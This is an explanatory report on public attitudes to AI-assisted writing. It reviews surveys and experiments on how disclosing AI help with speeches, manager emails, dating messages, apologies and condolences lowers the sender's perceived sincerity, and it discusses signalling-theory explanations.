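A single survey can't separate the effect of stage of life from that of generation. Every 25-year-old in a 2026 survey was born in 2000 or 2001, so the sample contains no 25-year-olds from an earlier generation and no 60-year-olds from theirs. The effect of familiarity with AI is slightly easier to separate from age, because some older people use chatbots daily and some young people never do, so researchers can compare users with non-users of the same age.

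Repeating the same question over many years helps more. Suppose that in 2046 pollsters again ask people born around 2000 whether they would let AI write an email. If their answers have changed to match those 45-year-olds gave in 2026, stage of life is the likelier explanation. If their answers haven't changed, while people born earlier and later answer differently, generation is the likelier explanation. If the answers of every age group have changed in the same way, the likely cause is something that happened to everyone, such as better tools or a scandal. Researchers call this a period effect.

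Even then the answer isn't automatic, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year. Imagine a simple model in which an opinion depends on all three:

opinion = a × age + p × survey year + c × birth year

Very different explanations based on ageing, events and generations can fit steady trends in opinion equally well, however many surveys there are. This is because a person's age is always the survey year minus their birth year. Adding 1 to a model's slope for age, subtracting 1 from its slope for survey year and adding 1 to its slope for birth year therefore leaves its predictions unchanged. Researchers have to add an assumption from outside the data, for example that growing older doesn't by itself change people's opinion of AI emails.

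Concern about AI has risen sharply among young adults in the U.S. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) describes a June 2026 survey that asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited, a question the centre has asked since 2021. According to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026), about 55% of under-30s were more concerned than excited, up 24 points from 2021, which implies a 2021 figure of about 31%. Among those aged 30 to 49, 51% were more concerned than excited in 2026.

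A new generation replacing an old one can't explain a rise that fast. The under-30 group covers ages 18 to 29, and people aged 23 to 29 in 2026 were already in it in 2021. If they had all kept their 2021 views, about 89% of the newcomers, aged 18 to 22, would have had to be concerned to bring the whole group up to 55%. That is hard to believe, so many young adults must have changed their minds. Meanwhile, the share of under-30s who use chatbots rose from 55% in 2024 to 66% in 2026, and it rose in every other age group too (Pew Research Center).

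The two YouGov polls, taken seven months apart, are the only repeated measure of AI use in writing by age. The share who never write with AI fell from 56% to 39% among people aged 30 to 44 and changed by 5 points or less in the other age groups. The margin of error on the 17-point drop is about 11 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it, although picking out the largest of four changes makes a fluke more likely. If the drop is real, it can't be generational, because the group's membership barely changes in seven months. Better tools or pressure from employers to use them could explain it.

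Questions about people's concern over AI in daily life don't measure what they think of a friend who used it. To learn whether today's young adults will come to forgive AI-written apologies, pollsters would have to ask about an apology every few years, in the same words, and record how much each person uses AI. Ideally, they would survey the same people each time and ask anyone who had changed their mind why.

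## How the answers differ between work, dating and politics

Someone who doesn't mind an AI-written meeting reminder may still resent an AI-written compliment. To detect this difference, a survey has to ask about particular occasions, not just "an email to someone". The most useful surveys cover political speeches, emails from managers and messages between people who met on dating apps.

### Speeches and news articles

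The easiest figures to compare come from a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey. It asked American adults to imagine seven scenarios, two of them about AI paintings and songs, in which they learned only afterwards that AI had been involved.

| Scenario | What respondents judged | More negative | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helped write a candidate's speech | The candidate | 71% | 25% |
| AI decides on a loan | Applying for the loan | 57% | 35% |
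| AI helped write a news article | The article | 56% | 36% |
| AI made a painting | The painting | 49% | 48% |
| AI recommended a doctor's treatment | The treatment | 45% | 41% |
| A customer service agent was a chatbot | The experience | 41% | 53% |
| AI made a song | The song | 38% | 58% |

Only the speech and the news article go out under a person's own name. In the customer service scenario the customer is talking to a chatbot, so there is no human sender to think less of.

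The speech drew the most disapproval, even though the AI only helped to write it and respondents were told to imagine that they had liked it. Only 3% said they would like the candidate more. The wording of the questions may partly explain this, because Pew asked whether people would like the candidate less, but for the news article it asked whether they would like the article less. People often judge a text more kindly than its sender, so the figure for the news article might well have been above 56% if Pew had asked about the journalist.

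People may also be quick to think less of politicians. Earlier Pew research found that Americans generally take a negative view of AI in politics and journalism. Many candidates have speechwriters, so listeners may not have expected the candidate to write the speech alone. None of the seven scenarios involved a human ghostwriter, so we can't tell how much of the 71% is about AI and how much is about a candidate reading out someone else's words.

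Reactions also differ by race and ethnicity. Among White adults, 62% would react negatively to learning that AI had written an informative news article, compared with 51% of Asian, 44% of Hispanic and 42% of Black adults.

### Praise from a manager

At work, recipients usually know the sender. *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which Peter Cardon of the University of Southern California and Anthony Coman of the University of Florida surveyed 1,158 full-time American professionals who spent at least half their working time on a computer. Each read one of eight versions of an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals.

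The email came either from the participant or from the participant's supervisor. The AI's part in it ranged from light editing to writing most of the text from a short prompt, and some participants could also see the prompt. Highlighting showed which passages AI had written or edited, according to USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*. Participants therefore knew much more about the AI's role than the people who read John's text about the neighbourhood event, which had only a vague label. But because every participant knew that AI had helped, the experiment measures the penalty for using more AI, which is slightly different from the disclosure penalty.

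University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that 83% of participants considered a supervisor sincere when the supervisor had used a little AI to write a message, but only 40% to 52% did when the supervisor had used a lot. The range probably reflects the two versions of heavy use, one with the prompt visible and one without. The share who found the message professional fell from 95% with light use to between 69% and 73% with heavy use. The share who agreed that the supervisor was the author fell from 93% with light use to 25% with heavy use and no visible prompt.

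With 1,158 people split among eight versions, each version had about 145 people, so the margin of error on a difference between two versions is roughly 10 points. The drop in sincerity was at least 31 points, so chance can't explain it.

The quality of the emails doesn't explain the distrust either. The experiment found that people can think badly of a boss even when they think well of the email, and participants rated the heavily assisted messages as no less effective, and sometimes as slightly more effective. The same researchers, Coman and Cardon, had found similar views of AI-generated messages in an earlier experiment, *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing*. They showed three types of message to 887 working adults, only some of whom knew about the AI, and participants generally viewed the messages favourably in every condition.

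People can also accept a supervisor's use of AI and still think less of the supervisor. Dolan reports that most participants said they had no problem with it, even when the supervisor had used a lot of AI. In the group where only about 40% found the supervisor sincere, at least a tenth must therefore have accepted the AI use without finding the supervisor sincere.

Explaining their answers, some participants called heavy AI use lazy or dishonest, and some thought a manager should be able to write a simple email. HR Dive quotes one who objected to a boss praising the team and then asking for even more work: "you could not even be bothered to write the praise/request yourself". Others were more forgiving. One, aged 18 to 29, pointed out that some senders may lack the skill to write an efficient message. Cardon and Coman also cite earlier studies in which writing errors reduced trust in the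 sender, so a manager with poor grammar may benefit from a little AI help.

The only email in the experiment was praise, so the experiment did not test the common summary of the study, that AI is fine for meeting reminders and bad for praise. The summary may be true, but the contrast comes from participants' comments and from Cardon's other research. According to USC Marshall, workers in that research tolerated AI in routine messages and judged it more harshly in performance reviews, persuasive writing and sympathy emails. The experiment also can't support the University of Florida article's statement that employees can often detect AI-generated text, because the researchers had marked the AI's passages for the participants. Cardon says that people in past research struggled to tell the difference.

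### Messages from a match

Match Group, which owns Tinder, Hinge, Match.com and OkCupid, ran the most quoted dating survey of 2026. It surveyed about 1,000 American singles aged 18 to 39 between 13 April and 8 May. According to Match Group's *AI Is Everywhere. Romance is Still Off-Limits*, 47% viewed AI in romantic contexts negatively, while 64% could see it helping with their dating. These figures add up to 111%, so at least 11% of respondents held both views.

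The 64% figure counts people open to some kind of AI help. No single task drew more than 27%, the share for both keeping a conversation going and building a stronger profile. Starting a conversation drew 26% and planning a date 24%. Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* (2026) reported that 64% say AI helps them with profiles and conversations, which makes it sound as though they had already tried it.

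The 47% is harder to interpret, because "romantic contexts" could include dating a chatbot. Singles disliked that idea far more than AI help with dating, and negative views of it outnumbered positive ones by about four to one. Two in five singles, and 51% of women aged 18 to 24, would refuse to date someone who used an AI companion app. These answers concern chatbots as romantic rivals, so they don't show how a single person would react to learning that a match's charming message came from ChatGPT.

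In Match's 2025 study of American singles, 36% considered AI-generated conversation a dealbreaker and 44% said the same of AI-altered photos, according to Global Dating Insights. In a 2026 Match Group survey of 3,000 British singles, a third said they would end a date if they found out that the other person had used AI to write messages. *Næsten fire ud af ti singler har prøvet det* ("Nearly four in ten singles have tried it"), a Danish article by Qvist (2026), also reports that more than a quarter liked the idea of two people's AI assistants talking to each other to see whether their owners would get on, but most called it unacceptable.

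Among British singles, 39% had used AI in their own dating lives. The share was 66% for Generation Z and 53% for millennials (born from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s). These uses included choosing date ideas and checking whether photos were real, as well as writing messages. Tech Times UK's *AI Is Changing Dating App Photos* (2026) gives a figure close to 39% for American singles in 2026, up from 26% in Match's study a year earlier.

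Other estimates of use vary for the usual reasons of wording and sample:

- In the United States, the matchmaking service Arrows found in February 2026 that 54% of 1,008 singles had used AI for some aspect of dating, as Global Dating Insights' *Arrows Survey* reports. Men were more likely than women to have it write pickup lines (41% against 27%), and women were more likely to have it analyse chats or give advice (52% against 39%).
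- In Germany, Bitkom, a trade association for the digital industry, asked specifically about text in chats. 19% of people who used dating platforms had used AI-generated text there.
- In India, the dating app Aisle surveyed 8,240 urban singles, half of them from Generation Z. FHM India's *Half of India's singles now let AI check their dating texts* (2026) reports that 51.2% ran messages through AI before sending them.

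Many of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Hinge offers AI-powered conversation starters and profile feedback, and Tinder uses AI to suggest matches, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026). Match Group, which owns both apps, benefits from the findings that singles welcome help with profiles and conversations but scorn AI companions, which compete with dating apps for lonely people's time. The numbers may still be accurate, but the company chose the questions and decided which answers to publish. The British finding that a third would end a date over AI-written messages is easier to believe, because it is awkward for a company that helps people write them.

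Daters seem less enthusiastic about AI than the dating industry. Fortune (2025) reported that nearly half of about 1,000 dating app users surveyed by Bloomberg Intelligence said AI made no difference to them in creating a profile or talking to matches. Boston University's *Plenty of skepticism of AI in dating apps, especially among women* (February 2025) found that 50% of American adults thought dating apps had too many machines posing as people to be trusted, and 61% thought most people on the apps lie. A dater who already expects lies may see an AI-written message as another one, but a worker reading an email from a manager they know has less reason to do so.

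### Excusing oneself

In both work and dating, people judge their own use of AI less harshly than other people's. When Cardon and Coman's participants imagined the congratulatory email as their own, they rated it about the same whether AI had written a little of it or most of it. When the email came from the supervisor, the amount of AI made a large difference to their ratings.

Cardon, quoted by USC Marshall, attributes this to employees assuming that they have read through their own email and made sure it sounds like them, but that their manager hasn't taken the time. The assumption is somewhat fair, because Maya knows how much care she took over the draft of her apology, while Tom has to guess.

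However, the experiment changed two things at once, because the supervisor is both another person and someone with power over the participant. People might be much more lenient about a colleague, and Dolan notes that the results may not carry over to messages between peers.

The Indian survey found a double standard even though it didn't involve bosses. In it, 24.3% of singles used AI themselves but would mind if a match did the same. If this is a share of everyone surveyed, and users include at least the 51.2% who ran messages through AI, then fewer than half of the users held this view, and the rest were either consistent or unsure. German users were stricter with themselves, at least in one survey by the dating platform Gleichklang. *Künstliche Intelligenz beim Online-Dating* (2026) reports that most people who used AI for online dating rejected it.

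Even before chatbots, daters expected more effort from matches than they made themselves. Fortune (2026) describes a 2024 study by Coduto and Jesse Fox of 37 dating app users, who sent generic opening lines but dismissed matches who did the same. AI may simply have made this double standard easier to maintain.

### Which occasion draws the most disapproval

Putting the occasions in order means comparing questions that measure different things.

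| Occasion | Reaction | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's speech, AI helped | Would like the candidate less | 71% |
| Manager's praise, mostly AI | Did not call the manager sincere | 48–60% |
| News article, AI helped | Would like the article less | 56% |
| Dating conversation by AI, US, 2025 | Would consider it a dealbreaker | 36% |
| Dating messages by AI, Britain, 2026 | Would end the date | About 33% |
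| Manager's praise, lightly edited by AI | Did not call the manager sincere | 17% |

The dating figures look low mainly because they measure a severe reaction. Ending a date is a much bigger step than liking a politician a bit less. The Indian survey recorded both mild and severe reactions to AI-made or AI-enhanced photos. It found that 40.2% would feel deceived and probably unmatch, and another 36.4% would be bothered but not necessarily unmatch. So only about half of the people who minded would probably unmatch. If the same were true of British singles and messages, the third who would end the date would imply that about six in ten minded. That is a guess across two countries and two kinds of deception, but it would put the figure for dating messages close to the one for the manager's praise.

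The people surveyed differ too. Pew's sample represents all adults, Cardon and Coman surveyed professionals with desk jobs, and the dating surveys covered singles, many of them young. The safest conclusion is that the speech bothers the most people, heavily assisted praise and dating messages bother fewer, and light editing bothers only a small number.

### Closeness, stakes or effort

Closeness can't be the whole explanation for the order, because the speech comes from a stranger and draws the most disapproval. It may still matter within a single relationship. Mason Naung, a 25-year-old student interviewed for the ABC News article, saw the point of using AI for a first message on Hinge but would consider it a "small red flag" later on. Match Group's figures don't show this difference, since about as many singles wanted help keeping a conversation going as starting one. But those singles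 were thinking about messages they would send, while Naung was thinking about messages he might receive.

Stakes explain the differences somewhat better. The two most negative reactions in Pew's survey were to AI's use in speeches, which can affect who governs, and in lending decisions, which can affect whether someone buys a house. But health matters at least as much to people, and fewer reacted badly to AI recommending a treatment (45%) than to AI making a painting (49%). About 13% would feel better about the treatment, the largest positive share in the survey. People seem to care about whether AI is likely to do the job well, as well as how much depends on it. Stakes also don't explain the reaction to the office email, since no one's livelihood depended on a message of congratulations.

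The expectation of personal effort fits the office results best. The occasion and the sender's rank stayed the same, but people thought less of the supervisor when AI did most of the writing. It would also explain why Cardon found workers harsher about AI in sympathy emails than in routine ones, and why people might accept AI help with an opening line, which nobody expects to be heartfelt. It fits the speech less well, because voters may not expect candidates to write their own. They probably do expect candidates to believe what they say, and AI help may make them doubt that. Experiments on apologies and wedding vows, where people expect the most effort, test the explanation more directly.

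These surveys can't separate the three explanations because they overlap. A message from someone close is often one that matters and one that the sender should have worked on. A vignette experiment could separate them by randomly varying closeness, stakes and expected effort. The sender could be an old friend or a new colleague, the message could concern a job or a borrowed umbrella, and it could be a thank-you or a set of directions. If effort is the explanation, AI help should lower people's opinion of the sender more for a thank-you than for directions, regardless of who sends the message or what is at stake.

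Such an experiment would still leave out the alternative that people actually face, which is no message at all. Dani Cohen, a 27-year-old business owner who also spoke to the Associated Press for the ABC News article, would much rather receive an AI-written farewell after a few dates than be ghosted (cut off without a word). A farewell is personal and somewhat painful, so on any of the three explanations it ought to be a bad use of AI. But Cohen was comparing it with silence rather than with a thoughtful note that the other person was never going to write.

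## Experiments in which readers are told that AI helped

Cohen compared an AI-written farewell with silence. Experiments on the disclosure penalty, like the one with John's apology, use a stricter comparison. They compare a message that AI supposedly helped write with the same words from someone who wrote them alone.

Comparing AI drafts with human notes would be less informative than keeping the words the same, because readers might rate the drafts lower simply for being bland. Keeping the words the same usually involves some deception. Some researchers show everyone human-written text and say that AI wrote it, while others show everyone AI-written text without disclosing it. The penalty has appeared with both methods, so it can't just be a reaction to the way chatbots write.

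### Rental hosts in a mixed crowd

Such experiments predate ChatGPT. In *How the Perception that Profile Text was Written by AI Affects Trustworthiness* (2019), Jakesch, French and colleagues asked Americans to imagine choosing a host on a site like Airbnb. Participants read ten short profiles, all written by real hosts, and rated from 0 to 100 whether each host would keep a clean home, care about their needs and deal with them honestly. Each host's trust score was the average of the three ratings.

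The first experiment had 389 usable participants. Half believed the hosts had written their own profiles. The other half watched a ten-second video of an invented system that turned a host's Facebook page into a profile, and believed this system had written all ten profiles. The average trust score was 66.64 in each group.

Jakesch and colleagues then told new participants that AI had written some of the profiles and hosts had written the rest, without saying which were which. The more strongly people suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted the host. This correlation alone doesn't show that suspicion lowered trust, because readers who dislike a host may be quicker to suspect AI.

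The third experiment dealt with that problem. The researchers picked 15 profiles that people tended to think were AI-written and 15 that people tended to think were human-written, then showed 208 participants five of each. Participants who believed that hosts had written everything gave the AI-like profiles slightly higher scores than the others, 71.1 against 69.3. Another group saw the AI-like profiles labeled "generated profile" and the others labeled "regular profile", and gave them about 68.7 and 71.3 respectively. So the "generated profile" label lowered scores by about 2.4 points, and the "regular profile" label may have raised them by about 2, although that increase could be chance.

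Readers distrusted AI-written profiles only when they thought that other hosts had written their own. Jakesch and colleagues called this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. One interpretation is that when a website uses AI to write every profile, guests learn nothing about any particular host from the use of AI. If so, the distrust might disappear once everyone uses AI.

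Later experiments make that less likely, at least for personal messages. Their participants often saw only one message and still thought less of the sender. They presumably compared it with messages they had received before, since most people have received apologies that somebody wrote without help.

### Condolences and apologies

A profile is an advertisement to strangers, so it is a weak test of how people react to personal messages. *Will AI Console Me when I Lose my Pet?* (Liu, Mittal and colleagues, 2022) tested messages closer to personal ones. The researchers wrote 12 emails themselves, which were questions about a product, party invitations, or condolences on the death of a pet. Each of 147 online participants read all 12, with a notice above every email about who wrote it. A third of the participants read that the sender wrote the email, another third that the sender wrote it with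 the help of a "smart auto-complete system", and the rest that an advanced AI system wrote it on the sender's behalf.

Participants answered three questions about the sender's ability, good intentions and honesty, and Liu and colleagues averaged the answers into a trust score from 1 to 5.

| Email | Sender alone | Sender with auto-complete | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product question | 3.40 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
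| Party invitation | 3.93 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Condolences | 4.59 | 4.42 | 4.18 |

Trust fell with each increase in AI's role, for every kind of email. From the sender alone to the AI system, it fell by 0.41 points for condolences, 0.28 for product questions and 0.22 for invitations. Liu and colleagues also give overall averages (4.02, 3.68 and 3.51) that imply a penalty of about 0.5 points, rather than the 0.3 implied by the table, so its exact size is uncertain.

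Condolences from an AI system scored higher than a product question from a human, although the researchers had expected people to trust AI condolences less than AI product questions. They suspected that readers trust AI text more when it seems intimate, but the difference may come from the survey questions. One question about the product email was whether the customer would buy the product, while one about the condolences was whether the sender really understood the friend's loss. A person can honestly ask about growing tomatoes indoors and never buy any seeds. Comparing the falls within each row is therefore safer than comparing scores in different rows.

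Liu and colleagues also interviewed ten students who had taken the survey. All ten thought it inappropriate to have AI write highly personal emails by itself. But they explained their ratings mostly by the email's tone and details such as names, and one had forgotten the notice about AI. Another worried about taking a sentence in a condolence message to heart and later finding out that AI had written it.

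*AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (Glikson and Asscher, 2023) reports three studies in which a colleague apologises after a conflict in a multilingual workplace, where people have practical reasons to use tools such as machine translation. When participants knew that the colleague had chosen to use AI tools, they found the apology less genuine and were less willing to forgive.

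Admitting to using the tools didn't help the colleague, just as openly crediting ChatGPT hadn't helped the Peabody office. But Glikson and Asscher found one exception. When the colleague used only one of the three available tools, the apology seemed as authentic as an unassisted one. They suggest that limited help leaves the final wording close to what the person meant to say. If that is right, Maya can probably have a program correct "you're dinner" without Tom doubting that she is sorry.

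### From computer code to wedding vows

These experiments all tested a narrow range of messages. Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, compared many more tasks in six studies with 3,935 British participants. They preregistered all six, publishing their predictions and methods before collecting data, which makes it harder to run many analyses and report only the favorable ones.

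The researchers asked what people thought of someone who gave a task to a tool such as ChatGPT, compared with someone who did it alone. The practical tasks included writing computer code, a daily schedule and a dinner recipe. The socio-relational tasks included writing a love letter, an apology, wedding vows and a marriage proposal. Collins, in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, also mentions planning a city tour for a friend, which is partly practical and partly socio-relational.

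The researchers varied the task, how much of it the AI did, and whether the user was open about using AI. An earlier version of *Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence*, with five studies, describes the difference in how much the AI did as using it as a tool versus delegating the task to it entirely. The researchers also looked at people who gave good reasons for using AI. Participants judged the user's character and motives, as well as the finished work.

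The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people who used AI for personal messages seemed less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. This held even when they finished the task themselves, had good reasons and were honest about using AI. Collins adds that it also held when the writing was of high quality. The results don't rule out that a good reason makes the penalty smaller.

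Practical tasks drew far less criticism. Claessens and colleagues conclude that using AI to save effort does not consistently make people think worse of someone's general character. This fits the office research, in which workers tolerated AI in routine messages. But the findings on the finished work differ. Cardon and Coman's participants thought a heavily assisted message of congratulations was no less effective, while Claessens and colleagues found that people also valued the outsourced work less. That may be because the value of a love letter depends much more on who wrote it than the value of a congratulatory email does.

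Collins illustrates the finding with a widely shared Reddit post by a newlywed who was deeply hurt to learn that ChatGPT had written her partner's wedding vows. She had presumably liked the vows when she heard them at the wedding.

### Warm messages and cold ones

In their second study of John and the neighbourhood event, Khadpe and colleagues had John apologise, thank the participant, brag about a success or blame the participant for a failure. They showed each of 280 people one of these messages, with or without the AI label, and asked them to rate John's warmth from 1 to 7.

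| Message from John | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made John seem much less warm when he apologised or said thank you. When he bragged or blamed, he seemed slightly warmer with the label, but the difference could easily be due to chance. So people don't automatically see someone who uses AI as less warm. But ratings of John's competence fell from 4.70 to 4.09 on average across the four messages.

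John also came across as warmer when he apologised with AI than when he blamed the participant without it. The comparison isn't exact, because the roles in the story also differed, but it suggests that an AI-assisted apology still has some value. This lends a little support to Cohen, although Khadpe and colleagues didn't test how people see John when he sends nothing.

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of writing, from diary entries and novels to news articles. Its 261 Japanese participants each read four texts and rated the author of every one. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, highlighted those sentences, and asked them to rate the author again. In fact, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written all of the texts.

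When readers were told that AI had helped, their ratings of the writer's trustworthiness and caring fell most if the text was addressed to someone the writer knew, such as a friend in hospital. On scales from −18 to 18, these writers lost about 2 points more on trustworthiness and 3 more on caring than writers of descriptive texts, such as encyclopedia entries. Their competence ratings seem to have fallen less than those for descriptive texts, perhaps because few readers expect a thank-you letter to prove expertise. Nakano and colleagues describe AI as boosting letter writers' competence, but their estimates seem to show only this smaller drop.

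Nakano and colleagues oddly classed the apology letter as persuasion, with a political speech and a comment on a news article, rather than as a personal letter. They were following an existing scheme for types of writing. Several participants objected to the use of AI in the apology. One, told that AI had written a tenth of it, said that even a little AI made them question whether it was sincere.

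### How large the penalty is

The penalty generally grows with the amount of help. Nakano and colleagues varied the stated percentage of AI help in steps of ten, and the author's ratings fell on all five measures as the percentage rose. Of the 103 comments that complained about a lack of effort, 77 came from readers who had been told 50% or more.

Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, described the AI's role in words instead. They showed 547 people a work email or social media post in which someone called JT argues for remote work. They told some participants that JT had written it alone, some that JT had used AI to refine and present their thoughts, and some that AI had written it with no oversight from JT.

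For the email, trust in JT was 5.53 out of 7 when JT wrote alone, 5.38 with AI's help and 4.11 when AI did everything. The difference between the first two scores could be due to chance. For the social media post, the same three scores were 5.59, 4.80 and 4.15, so even the milder help lowered trust. Perhaps people expect an office email to be polished and a post to be personal. One participant wrote that social media posts should come "from the heart".

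To compare experiments that use different scales, we can divide the fall in a sender's rating by the distance between the ends of the scale. For example, John's apology lowered his rating by 1.08 points on a scale from 1 to 7, a fall of 1.08 ÷ 6, or 18%.

| Experiment | Message | Stated role of AI | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Rental host's profile | Wrote it | 2% |
| Sahebi and colleagues | Work email | Refined it | 3% |
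| Liu and colleagues | Party invitation | Wrote it | 6% |
| Liu and colleagues | Condolences | Wrote it | 10% |
| Sahebi and colleagues | Social media post | Refined it | 13% |
| Khadpe and colleagues | Thanks | Wrote "parts" | 14% |
| Khadpe and colleagues | Apology | Wrote "parts" | 18% |
| Sahebi and colleagues | Work email | Wrote it | 24% |

The figures are only roughly comparable, since Khadpe and colleagues measured warmth and the others measured trust. But they vary widely, and not only with how much the AI did. A label saying that AI wrote "parts" of an apology did more harm than one saying that AI wrote a whole condolence email, perhaps because the vague wording led readers to assume the worst.

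The 18% fall is large compared with how much people's ratings of John varied. If the ratings followed a bell curve, more than nine in ten of those who saw no label gave him a higher warmth rating than the average among those who saw one.

Zhu and Molnar's participants, more than 1,300 Americans, also rated senders lower when told that a message was AI-generated, as Molnar reports in *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*. Schilke and Reimann, cited by Sahebi and colleagues, found that people had less trust in professors, analysts and artists who disclosed using AI. The main exception is a small study by Diamond, which detected no effect but asked about the messages rather than the senders.

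### Conspicuous labels and invented friends

A label like the one on John's message makes readers consider whether AI was used, which they might never have done otherwise, and they are asked to rate John immediately afterwards. Some participants will guess what the researchers are looking for and answer accordingly. This is a particular risk in the study by Nakano and colleagues, because participants answered the same questions twice, with only the news about AI in between.

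Yet many people overlook even a conspicuous label. Sahebi and colleagues told participants who had written the text, then immediately asked them who had written it. Only 4% got it wrong when JT had written alone, compared with 18% when AI had helped and 22% when AI had written everything. The researchers left these people out of their main analysis, but including them did not change the results.

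Liu and colleagues also excluded participants who misremembered the notice or summarised the emails badly, 82 of 229 in total. Excluding people who missed the notice makes sense for learning what readers think once they know about the AI. But it makes the results a poor guide to what a small line at the bottom of an email would do in practice, because readers who don't notice the line can't hold it against the sender.

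The size of the penalty also depends on what researchers compare the AI label with. Khadpe and colleagues compared it with no label, while Liu and colleagues compared it with a notice that the sender had written the email. In the study by Nakano and colleagues, some readers who learned that AI had written 0% of a text rated its author more highly than before. Part of the gap in some experiments may therefore come from readers giving authors higher ratings for writing without AI.

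Many of the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, or from Prolific, where Enock and Margetts's sample included unusually many users of language models. Nakano and colleagues found that readers who rated their own AI skills highly were more forgiving of AI-assisted authors. If that is also true in Britain and the United States, experiments on Prolific probably understate the penalty among people who rarely use chatbots. But the penalty has appeared in American, British and Japanese samples, so it is unlikely to be specific to one website.

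A harder problem is that the sender is invented. Participants know nothing about John except one message and one event, so a label on that message is a large part of their evidence about his character. Tom has known Maya for years and may remember that she once drove him to hospital or that she is always late, so one AI-assisted text should matter less to him. But it could also matter more, because he knows how she normally writes and has more to lose if she has stopped caring. The newlywed on Reddit was hurt by someone whose character she presumably knew better than anyone else's.

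Participants also only reported opinions. Jakesch and colleagues note that they didn't test whether people would refuse to rent from a host with an AI-written profile. Likewise, participants in Glikson and Asscher's studies who were less willing to forgive a colleague didn't have to work with that colleague afterward.

Sahebi and colleagues found some evidence that people don't predict their own reactions very well. They asked participants how, in general, they would view a text if its writer disclosed help from AI, on a scale where 4 meant neither more negatively nor more positively. The average answer was 4.17, so participants expected to be roughly neutral. That expectation was about right for JT's email but wrong for JT's post.

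## Why knowing about AI help lowers the sender's standing

People who misjudge how they will react to JT's post probably can't explain the reaction very well either. Researchers have therefore proposed explanations and tested the predictions that follow from each. Suppose Tom learns that ChatGPT wrote Maya's apology. He may think the apology no longer proves anything, because it took her no effort. He may also take the lack of effort as a sign that she doesn't care about him. He may find it harder to tell what she feels. Or he may feel tricked, because she passed off a program's words as her own.

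Tom could easily think all of these things at once, but they lead to different predictions about which messages should carry a penalty and what would remove it.

### Effort as proof

The explanation based on effort comes from signalling theory, which an economist and a biologist developed separately in the 1970s. A signal is something people can observe, such as a carefully written note, from which they infer something they can't observe, such as care. Applied to Maya's apology, the argument goes like this:

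1. Tom can't see whether Maya is sorry. He can only see what she does.
2. Saying "sorry" costs nothing, and people who aren't sorry want forgiveness too, so the word alone proves little.
3. Writing a thoughtful apology takes time and attention, and people take that trouble only if they expect to gain more than it costs them.
4. Tom's forgiveness is worth more to someone who cares about him.
5. A thoughtful apology is therefore evidence that the sender cares.
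6. A language model lets anyone produce the same apology in seconds, so the apology stops being evidence.

For example, suppose Tom's forgiveness is worth 10 points to a friend who cares about him and 3 to one who doesn't, and writing a thoughtful apology takes 5 points of effort. The caring friend would gain 5 by writing one and the indifferent friend would lose 2, so only the caring friend does it. If a chatbot reduces the effort to 1, the indifferent friend gains 2 and apologises too. Tom then gets equally thoughtful apologies from both and can't tell which friend cares.

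The theory also covers animals. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) gives the example of Thomson's gazelles, which leap into the air when wild dogs are near. Leaping uses energy, but the dogs are more likely to chase the gazelles that leap less, presumably because weak gazelles can't spare the energy.

Writing an apology may also be easier for someone who has spent all week regretting what they did. If it takes this person 4 units of effort and an unrepentant person 8, and forgiveness is worth 6 units to both, only the repentant person writes. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that the result then depends on how AI changes the effort each person needs. If AI makes the effort equal, the apology no longer shows who is sorry. If AI halves it, to 2 and 4, the apology separates the two people only when the reward is worth between 2 and 4. It might still get Maya a lunch with Tom,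 but it couldn't show that she deserves forgiveness for something serious.

Nakano and colleagues found that the penalty for using AI grew with the share of the text that readers thought AI had written. Lee's *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까* ("Why recipients find AI-written apologies less sincere", 2026) describes two experiments from October 2026 whose participants were mostly Chinese university students. In one, 546 people played an instructor receiving an apology from a student, and in the other, 561 played a teacher receiving a thank-you letter. The messages carried a clear sign of AI help, an ambiguous sign or none, and the clearer the sign, the less sincere the message seemed. The signs accounted for roughly 14% of the variation in sincerity ratings for the apology and 9% for the thank-you letter, which are moderate or larger effects by social science standards.

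People also seem to value effort in general. Farooq and colleagues cite research showing that people judge work by how much effort they think went into it, and that customers value a service more when they can see the work behind it.

### Mental proof

Effort alone wouldn't satisfy Tom, because Maya could spend three hours on an apology for arriving late to his birthday dinner when in fact she never came. Wojtowicz and DeDeo therefore extend the theory to "mental proof", their term for any observable action that people take to certify a hidden fact about their own minds, such as what they intend or understand. Costly signals can provide such proof, and so can what cryptographers call proof of knowledge.

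In cryptography, a proof of knowledge is a way for one party to convince another that they know something, such as the solution to a very hard problem, while revealing little or nothing else. It should always work for someone who has the knowledge and almost never for someone who is bluffing. A driving test is similar. The examiner can't inspect what a learner knows, but someone who couldn't drive would be very unlikely to get through half an hour of traffic.

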